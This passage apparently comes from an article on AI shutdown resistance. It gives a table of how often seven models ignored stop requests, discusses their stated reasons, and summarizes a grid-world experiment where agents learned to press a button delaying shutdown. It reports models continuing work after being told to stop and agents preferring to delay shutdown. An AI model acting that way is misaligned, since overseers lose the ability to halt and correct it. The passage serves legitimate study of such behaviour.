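| Model | Ignored a request it could check | Ignored a request it could not check | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
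| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The models that most often ignored requests to stop that they could not check also rarely stopped for false ones, so some of what looks like resistance may be caution about fake instructions. When models could check a request but continued with command-line work, the reason they gave most often was that the request seemed suspicious. Others wrote that the task came first or was nearly finished. These explanations do not establish the models' motives, but they are more about the current task than about keeping later options open. The seven models also differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of varied training.

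Thorstad also describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. For example, a game might last two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. Agents trained with ordinary rewards often learn to press it, because a longer game lets them collect more coins. Cullen and colleagues used a reward that taught agents to choose randomly between the short and long games and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. Changing the reward was enough to remove the preference for delaying shutdown, but an agent that chooses the short game half the time collects fewer coins on average whenever the long game offers more.
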